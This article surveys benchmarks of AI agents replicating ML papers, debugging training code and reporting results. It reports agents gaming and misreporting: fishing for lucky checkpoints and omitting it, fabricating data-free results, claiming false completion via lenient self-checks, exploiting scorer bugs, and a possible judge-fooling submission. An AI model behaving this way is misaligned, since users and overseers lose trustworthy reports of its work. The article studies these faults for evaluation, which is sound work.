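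A code development requirement is met if the source code appears to implement something correctly. An execution requirement is met if the script actually ran it, and a result match requirement is met if the output agrees with a finding in the paper. Every requirement has a weight relative to its neighbours. Here is an invented rubric for a paper that claims that a new optimiser trains a model in fewer steps (weight 3) and that the gain disappears without a warm-up phase (weight 1).

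| Claim | Requirement | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | The optimiser's code is correct | Code development | 1 | Yes |
| Fewer steps | Training runs with the old and new optimisers finish | Execution | 1 | Yes |
| Fewer steps | The new optimiser needs fewer steps | Result match | 2 | No |
| Warm-up matters | The code can switch off the warm-up | Code development | 1 | Yes |
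| Warm-up matters | The run without warm-up finishes | Execution | 1 | No |
| Warm-up matters | The gain disappears | Result match | 2 | No |

The claim about fewer steps scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.50, and the claim about the warm-up scores (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The whole submission then scores

(3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.44

This agent gets 44% without reproducing either finding, so a PaperBench score is not the share of a paper's results that an agent has replicated. Starace and colleagues give partial credit so that small improvements between models are visible in the scores.

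Experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission by hand, so the language model o3-mini grades each requirement instead, which costs about $66 per submission. On partial replications of five papers that people had also graded, it was right about 83% of the time. In poor submissions, it evidently passes far fewer than 17% of unmet requirements by mistake. At that rate, a submission that met no requirements would score around 17%, but the weakest agent scored 2.6%.

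A dishonest submission could be a bigger problem. For result match requirements, the judge receives the script, its log and the output files but not the rest of the source code, so a program that merely prints the expected numbers might pass. Starace and colleagues would like their judge stress-tested with adversarial submissions. Somebody should do this before trusting a high PaperBench score from a newer model, since newer models have gamed other scoring programs.

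### People and agents in 2025

The agents in the original study had one A10 GPU, a much weaker chip than the H100, and up to 12 hours per paper. Most of them stopped early, claiming they had finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried another scaffold, which removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work in small steps.

| Model | Score, simple scaffold | Score, no early stopping |
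|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Changing the scaffold nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's. Starace and colleagues suspect that their new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models, so we can't tell from the table which of the two models was better at replication.

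The people in OpenAI's human baseline worked part-time for up to four weeks on the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the best of the three attempts at each of the four papers continued. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 tracked hours, people averaged 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

As in RE-Bench, the AI led at first and people overtook it later. After the first hour, o1's score mostly levelled off. The people's scores rose slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and passed o1's after about a day. More time hardly helped o1, which averaged 24.4% over all 20 papers with 12 hours and 26.0% with 36.

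People had an advantage because their score was the best of three, whereas o1's was an average over three runs. The published margins of error suggest that taking o1's best run on each paper would have added roughly five points at most, leaving people about ten points ahead. People also chose papers familiar to them, and how much this helped is harder to estimate.

### Writing the code, running it and matching the result

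OpenAI also released a cheaper version of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the code and grades only the code development requirements. o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold.

We can use these two numbers to estimate where o1 lost its points. Suppose that code requirements carry a share *w* of the weight in the full test, and that o1 meets them equally often in both versions. Its average score on the other requirements is then

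(24.4 − 43.4*w*) ÷ (1 − *w*)

o1 scored about 15% on running experiments and matching results if code has a third of the weight, and about 5% if code has half. Either way, o1 was much better at writing code than at getting results from it, though it still failed more than half of the code requirements.

The estimate doesn't separate running the experiments from matching their results. But Starace and colleagues describe result match requirements as particularly hard to meet, and an agent can't match the result of an experiment that never ran. They allowed 12 hours for each rerun, but the agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes. Few of the experiments in these papers would finish that quickly on an A10, so most agents had probably submitted code that made a plausible start but ran few real experiments.

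Code-Dev scores are a poor substitute for scores on the full test. For o1, the correlation between the two was 0.48, so Code-Dev scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in full scores.

These scores are from early 2025, when models lost track of long tasks much sooner than they do now. A new model would very likely score higher, but part of the gain could come from memorized solutions, because the original code for almost all of the 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this to affect the models they tested, but warned that later models might have been trained on the solutions.

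### Speedrun records, with and without hints

PaperBench gives every agent the whole paper, while *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* varies how much the agent is told. In each task, the agent starts from the training script of one speedrun record and tries to reproduce the next record's improvement. The same task tests rediscovery when the agent gets no hint and replication when it gets pseudocode or a paper-like description of the change.

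Suppose the next record cut the training time from 200 seconds to 180. An agent reaches 196 seconds without a hint and 190 with a full description, so it has recovered 20% and then 50% of the speedup. The 30 points that the description added are the value of knowing the idea. The agent still fell 50 points short when it knew what to do, and that half is a failure to carry the idea out. (These figures are invented.)

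In June 2025, reasoning models in the best scaffolds of the time struggled even when given detailed hints. This is more surprising than the low scores on PaperBench, because speedrun scripts finish within minutes, so an agent can quickly find out that its version is too slow and try again. It also starts with a working program. However, the changes it had to make ranged from new algorithms to hardware-specific adjustments, and a written description leaves many details of both open.

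Nobody can repeat the no-hint version fairly with current models, because they may already know the records, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.7.

### Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hour test

A fair rediscovery test needs an idea that is good, published and missing from the model's training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built its InnovationEval around such an idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the early results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $10,500 at $3.49 an hour, and no internet access.

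Epoch compared the two models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a paper that neither model had seen. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. In SDPO, a model learns from its own predictions. It can predict a better answer when given feedback on what went wrong in an earlier attempt, and training then makes the model more likely to give that answer without the feedback.

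The agents had to carry out almost the whole project, from thinking of ideas to deciding when to give up. Epoch had already chosen the research area, the baseline and the metrics.

Neither agent came close to SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that the task's rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

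To illustrate with invented numbers, if the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60, Sol's method would score 53.5 with no time limit and 51.5 when held to a similar schedule. The lower figure is the better one to use, because anyone with time for a slower method could instead use the extra time to train with the faster one.

Fable 5's technique did not improve the model. Both agents still reported progress, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own repeats. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were, so Epoch's researchers had to check every claim themselves.

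*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) makes this kind of fishing much less useful. It gives an agent four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. The agent submits the modified source code instead of a trained model, and a fixed evaluator computes the final score afterwards. A lucky checkpoint from the agent's own runs therefore can't raise its score, though luck could still mislead the agent when it decides which version of the code to keep.

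The results are a bit surprising compared with those from the speedrun's optimiser track, where Prime Intellect also told its agents only that a better method existed. Fable 5 recovered most of the human lead there and did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an agent could get far on that track with known ingredients, such as limits on the size of each update, whereas SDPO was new to both models. Post-training experiments probably also need much more compute. If one run takes 30 GPU-hours, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows 100 runs, compared with more than 15,000 runs of the main speedrun's record script.

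The InnovationEval result is good evidence that these two agents could not match a successful human project, but it does not show whether they are worse than ordinary researchers. The test has so far used one problem, and people picked SDPO as the standard after it had worked. Other researchers were presumably trying to improve post-training at around the same time, and most of them won't have found anything as good. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might have failed too. Epoch would need to give several teams the same baseline and budget to find out how the agents compare with them. Owen and Bye expect results to improve, since they think that models from a year earlier would have scored far lower.

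### Models that already knew the answer

While Epoch was finishing its work, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. This made the experiment unsuitable as a test of rediscovery for these models, but useful as a test of replication.

Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO as its source, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results, and the change it then claimed as its main innovation contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts did as well as the original, and Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still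 bottlenecks.

Fable 5.1's decision to give up is worth a closer look, because a failed run should lead to different decisions in replication and discovery. Suppose an idea is good with probability *g*, the code is correct with probability *c*, and a run succeeds only if both are true. After one failed run, the probability that the idea is good is

*g*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *gc*)

If the code is correct 70% of the time, a new idea with a 10% chance of being good has only a 3% chance after one failed experiment, so the engineer should usually drop it. A published method that started with a 95% chance still has an 85% chance after the same result, and a bug is the likely cause. Three failures with independently written versions would lower that chance to about a third, but experiments in the same project often share a bug.

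An agent that remembered how well SDPO had worked therefore had good reason to keep debugging. We can't be sure that Fable 5.1 remembered this, or that its experiments pointed to a bug it could have found. But knowing that an answer exists is one of the main reasons replication is easier than discovery, and an agent gets little benefit from that knowledge if it abandons a proven method as quickly as an untested one.

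### When agents choose their own training method

Research on ordinary post-training seems to contradict Owen and Bye. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines 1,338 attempts by agents to train a model for a particular benchmark. On each of the seven benchmarks, the submitted models scored higher on average than the starting models. In one attempt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Claude Code trained four successive versions and raised the score from 10% to 65% within four hours. The paper calls frontier agents "reliable executors" and concludes that their main limitation is something other than execution.

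Both findings can be right, because the tasks differ. An agent that may use any method will usually pick one it knows, such as training on examples of good answers, and can do the work competently even if it would struggle to build an unfamiliar algorithm from a description. To match SDPO's gains, however, an agent could not rely on a method it already knew.

Beating the starting model can also be easy. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where agents train small models in five subject areas, the largest relative gain was in medicine, from 23.65% to 38.46%. The starting model often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option, so some of this gain came from learning the answer format rather than medicine. Averaged over all areas and three starting models, scores rose by 2.3 points with Claude Code and 0.6 with Codex, and fell by 0.3 with a third agent system, CheetahClaw.

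*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares agents with a more demanding baseline, a training recipe built by experts. The starting model, GLM-4.7-Flash, solved 65 of 173 programming and other development tasks. The experts' recipe raised its average score across the two sets of tasks from 0.384 to 0.539, and three agents came very close to that result.

| Who trained the model | Score | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
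|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' recipe | 0.539 | 37 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.533 | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.530 | 39 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.518 | 32 | 12 |
| MiniMax M3 in Codex | 0.182 | 8 | 44 |

The last two columns count tasks that the model could solve only after training or only before it. The run with MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, seriously damaged the trained model's performance. Seven other runs with open-weight models produced gains too small to distinguish from chance.

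The tie at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. Opus 5.5's model beat the experts' model on 18 tasks and lost to it on 18. When two models differ on 36 tasks, chance alone typically produces a gap of 6 tasks (the square root of 36), so a gap has to reach about 12 tasks, or 7% of the total, to stand out clearly. The experts' recipe could be several points better, and this test would probably miss it.

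## Debugging training code

Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, a method known to work, after several experiments failed, and a bug in its own code may well have caused the failures. Bugs like this are hard to find because a faulty training program often runs to the end and reports a believable score.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides bugs in these libraries into crashes and silent bugs. A crash usually comes with an error message. If a program tries to multiply two tables of numbers whose sizes don't match, for example, the message gives the line and often both sizes. A silent bug raises no error and leads to a silent failure, in which the run finishes and reports a number that doesn't mean what it seems to. Here are three typical causes:

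- **A wrong mask.** A language model's attention mask should hide later tokens. If it is off by one position, the model can see the token it has to predict, and its loss becomes impossibly good. If the mask hides too much, the loss just ends a little high.
- **A leaked label.** A program that predicts pneumonia might use a column of prescriptions that doctors wrote after the diagnosis. It will score very well in validation and be useless for new patients.
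- **A mis-stepped schedule.** Suppose the learning rate should shrink over 45 epochs (passes through the data) of 200 batches each, but the code advances the schedule after every batch. The schedule then ends after 45 of the 9,000 updates, and the model does 99.5% of its training at the lowest rate.

Running out of GPU memory is an intermediate case. The program stops, but the error message gives only the line where memory ran out. The cause may be a loop elsewhere that keeps data in memory after it is needed. Halving the batch size may stop the error, but it also changes how the model trains and doesn't fix the loop.

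No general test can detect silent bugs, because the correct output depends on the function and its inputs. The fault may also be in a library rather than in the engineer's own code. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) documents 77 reproducible silent bugs in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking training across many GPUs, reports three new silent bugs in the latest stable releases of two NVIDIA libraries, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

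### A silent bug with numbers

In an invented example, a program that sorts images into ten classes reaches a respectable-looking 88% validation accuracy, but a published program with the same model and data reaches 94%.

An experienced engineer might start with the loss before any training. As on the speedrun, the loss is −ln *p*, but *p* is now the probability of the right class. An untrained model should have no strong preference among the ten classes, so the loss should be about

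−ln(1/10) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

The observed loss is 2.30, so the program passes this check. A loss of 6.91 would have suggested that the model had 1,000 outputs instead of ten, and a loss of 5 would have suggested that its starting weights were too large.

Next, the engineer trains the model on a single batch of 32 images for a few hundred steps. A working network memorises them, and its loss falls almost to zero. This one classifies all 32 correctly, but its loss stops at 1.46 however long it trains, which corresponds to a probability of e^−1.46, or about 23%, for the right class. Such low confidence is strange for a model that gets every answer right. A shortage of data can't be the cause, since the model only has to memorise 32 images.

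The engineer then runs the published program on the same batch and compares the outputs of the final layer. In the published program, these are raw scores, some negative and some well above 1. In the faulty program, they all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the model has already turned its scores into probabilities. The loss function expects raw scores and converts them again with the same formula, called softmax. Even if the model gives the right class a 1 and the other nine a 0, the second conversion yields only

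e¹ ÷ (e¹ + 9e⁰) = 2.718 ÷ 11.718 ≈ 0.232

and −ln 0.232 is 1.46, exactly where the loss stopped.

Checking the gradients, the slopes that training follows, confirms the diagnosis. At the start of training, they are a tenth as large as in the published program because the extra conversion multiplies them by each class's probability, 1/10. Deleting one line fixes the bug. The checks take a few minutes of GPU time in total.

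An agent that only watches accuracy could easily work around the bug instead of finding it. Because the gradients are too small, a higher learning rate will probably help, perhaps raising accuracy to 91%, and a larger network might add the other three points. The agent would then have logged a series of improvements without fixing the bug.

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real log in which Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, had to repair a program that detects insults in online comments. The only bug added random noise to the final test predictions, so it didn't affect the validation score, which was 0.804. The model knew that the correct program scored about 0.809 and wrongly attributed this small gap to the bug. It spent 43 turns adjusting how the program processed text and never opened the file that contained the noise.

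### Fix rates on planted bugs

Wu and colleagues built the test from the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. For each competition, they prepared a working multi-file program and had an agent plant bugs in it. They also tested each bug alone in the correct program to see which ones lowered the test score. The model under test could run any command and edit any file. A full repair had to restore at least 99% of the original performance and keep using the original modules, and a judge model had to confirm that every bug was gone.

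| Model | Full repairs out of 22, 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs | Share of single bugs fixed, 10-bug programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
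| Qwen3.5-9B after training on planted bugs | 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 81% |

The drop from 21 full repairs to 3 for Opus 5.5 looks like a collapse, but much of it is just multiplication. If the model fixes each bug with a probability of 0.81, and the bugs are independent, it will fix all ten with a probability of

0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

That is about 3 programs in 22. The share of individual bugs fixed is therefore a better measure of debugging skill, although an engineer who needs a correct program will care more about whether every bug is fixed.

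The test score is a poor guide to whether a program is correct. Opus 5.5 brought the score back to the required level in 14 of the programs with 10 bugs, but fully repaired only 3 of them. In the other 11, it made up for the remaining bugs by improving something else, as in the example with the higher learning rate. This is fine if the goal is a good Kaggle result, but in research it can invalidate later experiments. If someone runs an ablation on a program with a hidden bug, the component they remove may matter only because it was compensating for the bug.

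Every model that Wu and colleagues checked bug by bug fixed far fewer silent bugs than visible ones. "Silent" is used more narrowly here, only for bugs that leave the validation score intact but spoil the test predictions. In one case, shifting the class labels by one position left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the test score to 0.017. For most models, the hardest bugs were in the code that formats and writes out the predictions. Sonnet 5 fixed 19% of these and Opus 5.5 fixed 76%.

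Realistic bugs were also harder to remove than absurd ones. A judge model rated how plausibly a competent engineer could have made each mistake. Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the most plausible bugs, compared with 27–28% of the others. One plausible bug switched a dog-breed classifier into training mode only once, before the first epoch, instead of at the start of every epoch, so part of the network stayed frozen for 44 of the 45 epochs.

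But some of the "realistic" bugs are poor modelling choices rather than errors, such as a badly chosen amount of label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its answers. An engineer who had never seen the original program might leave that setting alone too. The fix rates therefore understate how well the models find actual errors. They may also be too low because Wu and colleagues switched off extended thinking for the Claude models and gave each model one attempt per program. With only 22 programs per level, Sonnet 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 on 10-bug programs could easily be luck. On the other hand, the models knew what score the correct program should reach, which an engineer working on a new idea would not know.

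After training, Qwen3.5-9B fixed as large a share of the bugs in 10-bug programs as Opus 5.5. Qwen had practised on other programs, so it can't have memorised the answers. It may have learned the style of the planted bugs, many of which came with a comment meant to justify the change. Even so, a small model seems able to improve quickly at debugging with practice.

Wu and colleagues did not ask engineers to repair the same programs, so we don't know whether fixing 81% of the bugs is better or worse than a person would do. *RepGen* (2026) includes people, but it is about reproducing bugs, which means writing code that reliably triggers them. The RepGen tool reproduced 85 of 106 real deep learning bugs, compared with about 64 for the best language model without it. In a controlled study with 27 developers, those who had the tool reproduced more bugs and took 57% less time. This is evidence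 that AI help makes part of debugging faster, but we can't infer from it how an agent working alone compares with an engineer.

### Patterns in the transcripts

Some strong models patch symptoms much more often than others. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) tests coding agents on scientific software, and one of its error categories covers agents that explored in the wrong direction or fixed the visible problem without tracing its cause. This category accounts for 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 71 errors on 119 tasks, but only 2 of Claude Opus 5's 62. The tasks did not involve training code, but an agent has the same incentive to patch symptoms whenever it can see a number it is supposed to improve.

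Weaker models often rewrite the program instead of repairing it. In a task about identifying who wrote horror stories, Qwen3.5-9B repeatedly rewrote the main file over 60 turns and fixed none of the ten bugs, which were all in other files. The trained version read every file and fixed seven bugs in one turn. The loss was then 0.429, still above the expected 0.416, so the model kept looking and found the other three. Training had mostly replaced the rewrites with small edits, which are better for debugging because a rewrite changes everything at once and may add new bugs.

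An agent can also get stuck in a loop, trying to fix an error that keeps coming back. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models got into such loops when writing code for medical AI experiments. An agent is likely to get stuck this way if it settles on one explanation and never questions it. In the image example, it might try six learning rates without considering whether the learning rate is the problem.

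*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a remedy, a research system called SAGE that considers several possible causes when an experiment fails. A judge model gave SAGE's papers an average score of 52.0, compared with 24.8 for a system that reflected on failures in the ordinary way. The difference probably exaggerates how much better SAGE is at diagnosis. A topic scored zero if the system produced no paper, so some of the gain must come from getting more experiments to run at all. AI Scientist-v2, a research agent from Sakana AI, scored 48.2. SAGE was still weak at analysing its results.

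Agents can also lose track of which version of a program produced which result. In an audit of papers by AI research systems, *ScientistOne* (2026) traced two wrong scores in AI Scientist-v2's papers to a machine setting. During the search, the program tuned itself and got a good score. When the auditors reran it, the setting made it skip the tuning and use default values, so its score no longer matched the one in the paper. In other cases, the system took numbers for its paper from different stages of the search. The auditors were checking a rival of their own system, but these errors are easy to verify by rerunning the code. An engineer avoids most of them by saving the exact code and settings with every result, which matters more for an agent that may try hundreds of versions in one search.

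### Environment faults and what remains

In early 2025, many agents' experiments would not run, so silent bugs could not yet affect their results. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 461 experiments from published AI papers, with incomplete code and 40 minutes for each. The best combination of model and scaffold completed 0.5% of them correctly from design to conclusion, with code that ran. Among execution failures, 29.4% came from the software environment, such as a missing library, and 23.8% from scripts and files, such as a model name that didn't exist. Only 3.2% were errors in the array operations that make up the training itself. The most common implementation failure, at 39.7%, was leaving out parts of the experiment.

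Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, found similar problems in the first version of AI Scientist, which they ran with GPT-4o. Coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 experiments, although the experiments used a simple recommendation algorithm that needed no GPU. Some that did run were no more useful. For example, one meant to save energy used more computing power, although the system reported better accuracy.

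Agents in 2026 are much better at getting experiments to run. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents completed all the engineering over six days without human help. Two projects are a small sample, but an agent that could not install libraries or fix broken scripts would not have completed the engineering for either.

This progress is easier to explain than progress on silent bugs would be. An environment fault produces an error message, other people have often met the same one, and the agent can tell it has fixed the fault because the program runs. Silent bugs such as a wrong mask or a leaked label have none of these features. The shadow evaluations also had compute budgets in the thousands of dollars, so they are weak evidence about training runs on hundreds of GPUs. The bugs in *TTrace* include outdated or wrongly scaled inputs to some operations, and *TTrace*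 found three of them only by trying many ways of splitting the work across GPUs.

Counting the experiments that run can also make results look better than they are. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* counts an experiment as successful if the program finishes, the loss goes down, the gradients don't explode and the program saves valid model weights. The image classifier that converts its scores twice meets all four conditions.

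## Failed runs that go unnoticed and results reported without checks

A careful engineer can miss a silent bug because nothing in the log looks wrong. Agents report false results even when the log clearly shows the failure.

Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training method improves a program that sorts images into two classes. The agent wrote the loading code so that if the dataset file is missing, the program generates 500 random images, prints a warning and carries on. This let it try out the rest of the program early on. Later, a typo in the file name stops the program from loading the real dataset, so it trains on 400 of the random images and tests on the other 100. It saves an accuracy of 0.54 for the old method and 0.61 for the new one. The agent opens the results file but not the log, and writes that the new method improves accuracy by seven percentage points.

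| Step | What goes wrong | Routine check |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | The program replaces the missing file with random images | Make the program stop if a file is missing |
| Training | The run takes nine seconds | Compare the running time and number of images with the plan, say 20 minutes and 50,000 images |
| Scoring | The old method scores 0.54 | Compare this with its published accuracy, say 0.93 |
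| Reading | The agent never sees the warning | Search the log for warnings before using any number |
| Writing | The paper names the real dataset | Trace every number to the run that produced it |

The first check takes one line of code. Once the paper is finished, a reader without the log has only the old method's low accuracy as evidence.

The agent in this example missed a failure, since it believed its own number. If it had known that the images were random and reported the gain anyway, it would have invented a result. The paper can look identical in both cases, and often only the transcript shows what the agent knew. Exploiting the scorer is a separate problem, in which an agent gets a high score by forbidden means, such as using a bug in the scoring program. Tracing the score to a log won't expose this, because the scoring program did produce it.

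### MLR-Bench: eight experiments out of ten

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from the topics of machine learning workshops. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the experiments for only ten hand-picked tasks. In eight of the ten, it reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data.

Two language models with access to the code and logs graded the work, and ten experienced conference reviewers graded the papers, two per paper. On a 10-point scale for soundness, the models gave an average of 3.73 and the reviewers 4.42. The reviewers relied mostly on the text and caught implausible numbers, such as a random baseline that scored 0.65 instead of about 0.5. The models found more cases because they could see what the code had done.

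In one case that Chen and colleagues traced through the logs, the agent failed to get the experiment running and worked around the failure by inventing simulated results. Agents continued to fabricate results even when explicitly instructed not to.

Later papers quote the result, eight out of ten, as a general rate of 80%. Ten experiments are too few to support that, since the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%. The model tested also dates from early 2025.

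### Leakage, metrics and selective reporting

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, on an invented task that neither could have seen before. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

Researchers tested for data leakage by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that has learned the rule perfectly will then score about 80% or 70%, so a score well above that ceiling suggests that the system has used the test answers. Neither system scored that high. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling in one of 20 runs, scoring 71% when the ceiling was 70%, and it had tested on only part of the data. If that part held 1,000 sequences, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.4 points.

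In another run in the same test, Agent Laboratory replaced the dataset with a synthetic one to speed up prototyping. Its papers disclosed neither this change nor the earlier one. AI Scientist-v2 used a subset of the data or made up new data in at least five runs, and its papers sometimes didn't mention it.

To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and arranged the noise so that one would look better. They found no sign that the systems deliberately reported the better-looking one. The systems chose arbitrarily, influenced partly by the order in which the prompt listed the metrics, and sometimes substituted a metric that the user hadn't asked for. Agent Laboratory also chose datasets arbitrarily, picking the first four on the list in 82% of 945 runs.

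The evidence of selective reporting is stronger. Both systems produce several candidate studies and use an internal scoring step to decide which to write up. Luo and colleagues took five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The scoring step still favoured candidates with high test scores. Selecting from noisy results in this way inflates the reported score, as it does with best-of-k scores, but here the selection uses the test data, so no untouched data remain for checking the result. The fault is in the scaffold, and a more honest model would not necessarily fix it.

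### The same faults in newer models

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so the right response was to report the obstacle and stop. Human annotators checked the 231 runs and found explicit misconduct in 15.6% of them. Including work that was methodologically unsound but not dishonest raised the figure to 34.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one task and GPT-5.2 in two, compared with 12 for Kimi 2.5 Pro.

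When the data were missing, all seven models generated their own, and only some disclosed it. In one run, a file meant to hold sensor readings contained only column names. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated statistics for machines that didn't exist and recommended a maintenance schedule.

These rates apply only to impossible tasks. If one real experiment in 20 had an obstacle like this, a 15.6% misconduct rate on those would affect fewer than 1% of all experiments. But agents may meet such obstacles much more often, since missing files and unavailable services are common in research.

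*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that should be possible. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers in fields such as plasma physics and scientific machine learning. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, and GPT-6 Astra judged their papers, code and logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common faults were a mismatch between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Only two contained hard-coded results.

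GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. The check is strict, because a submission has to meet about 18 criteria and one failure is enough to sink it. Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of its criteria. If these were independent, it would meet all 18 with a probability of

0.904¹⁸ ≈ 0.16

That is between two and three papers out of 15, so four is no worse than its 90.4% would suggest.

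Lee and colleagues also read 64 transcripts and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews. Comparing the finished runs with the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

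Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, asked whether agents had made up the false numbers in these papers. They traced 211 reported results from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper gave a single seed's result as the average of three, and another gave a running time of 1.57 seconds as an overhead of 1.57. The other six numbers were not in the files, though the agents may have calculated some of them without saving them.

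Most of these faults are therefore closer to unnoticed failures than to fabricated results. But to judge whether the 47 errors were honest copying mistakes, we would need to know how many made the agent's own method look better, because honest mistakes should make it look worse about as often.

Agents can also report unfavourable results. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the model calls and code from the shadow evaluations and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results instead. Epoch's two agents, by contrast, barely mentioned or left out the repeated runs behind their reported progress.

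### What human error rate to compare with

None of these studies had people do the same tasks, and papers written by people also contain many errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published papers on AI. It flagged an average of 4.66 objective mistakes per paper, and at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. People reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83%. The checker found 60% of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues had planted in other papers, so the true average is probably higher than 4.66.

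We can't compare that 24% to 36% with the agents' 114 failures out of 135. More than half of the problems the checker flagged were mathematical, such as a wrong formula or a flawed proof. The checker also had access only to the papers, so it could not have detected that an author ran nine seeds and reported ten.

A fair comparison requires knowing how often human projects fail the same integrity check. To measure this, scientists could carry out the same 15 follow-ups and submit their code and logs to a judge who doesn't know who wrote each paper. GPT-6 Astra failed on 4 of 15 papers (27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 55%). If people also failed about a quarter of the time, Astra would be as reliable as they are by this measure, while the six agents that failed every time would still be far worse.

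### Three time horizons for one model

When a model exploits the scorer, it can be impossible to say how capable the model is. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

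| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's time horizon, which depends on where its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the four cheating attempts are discarded.

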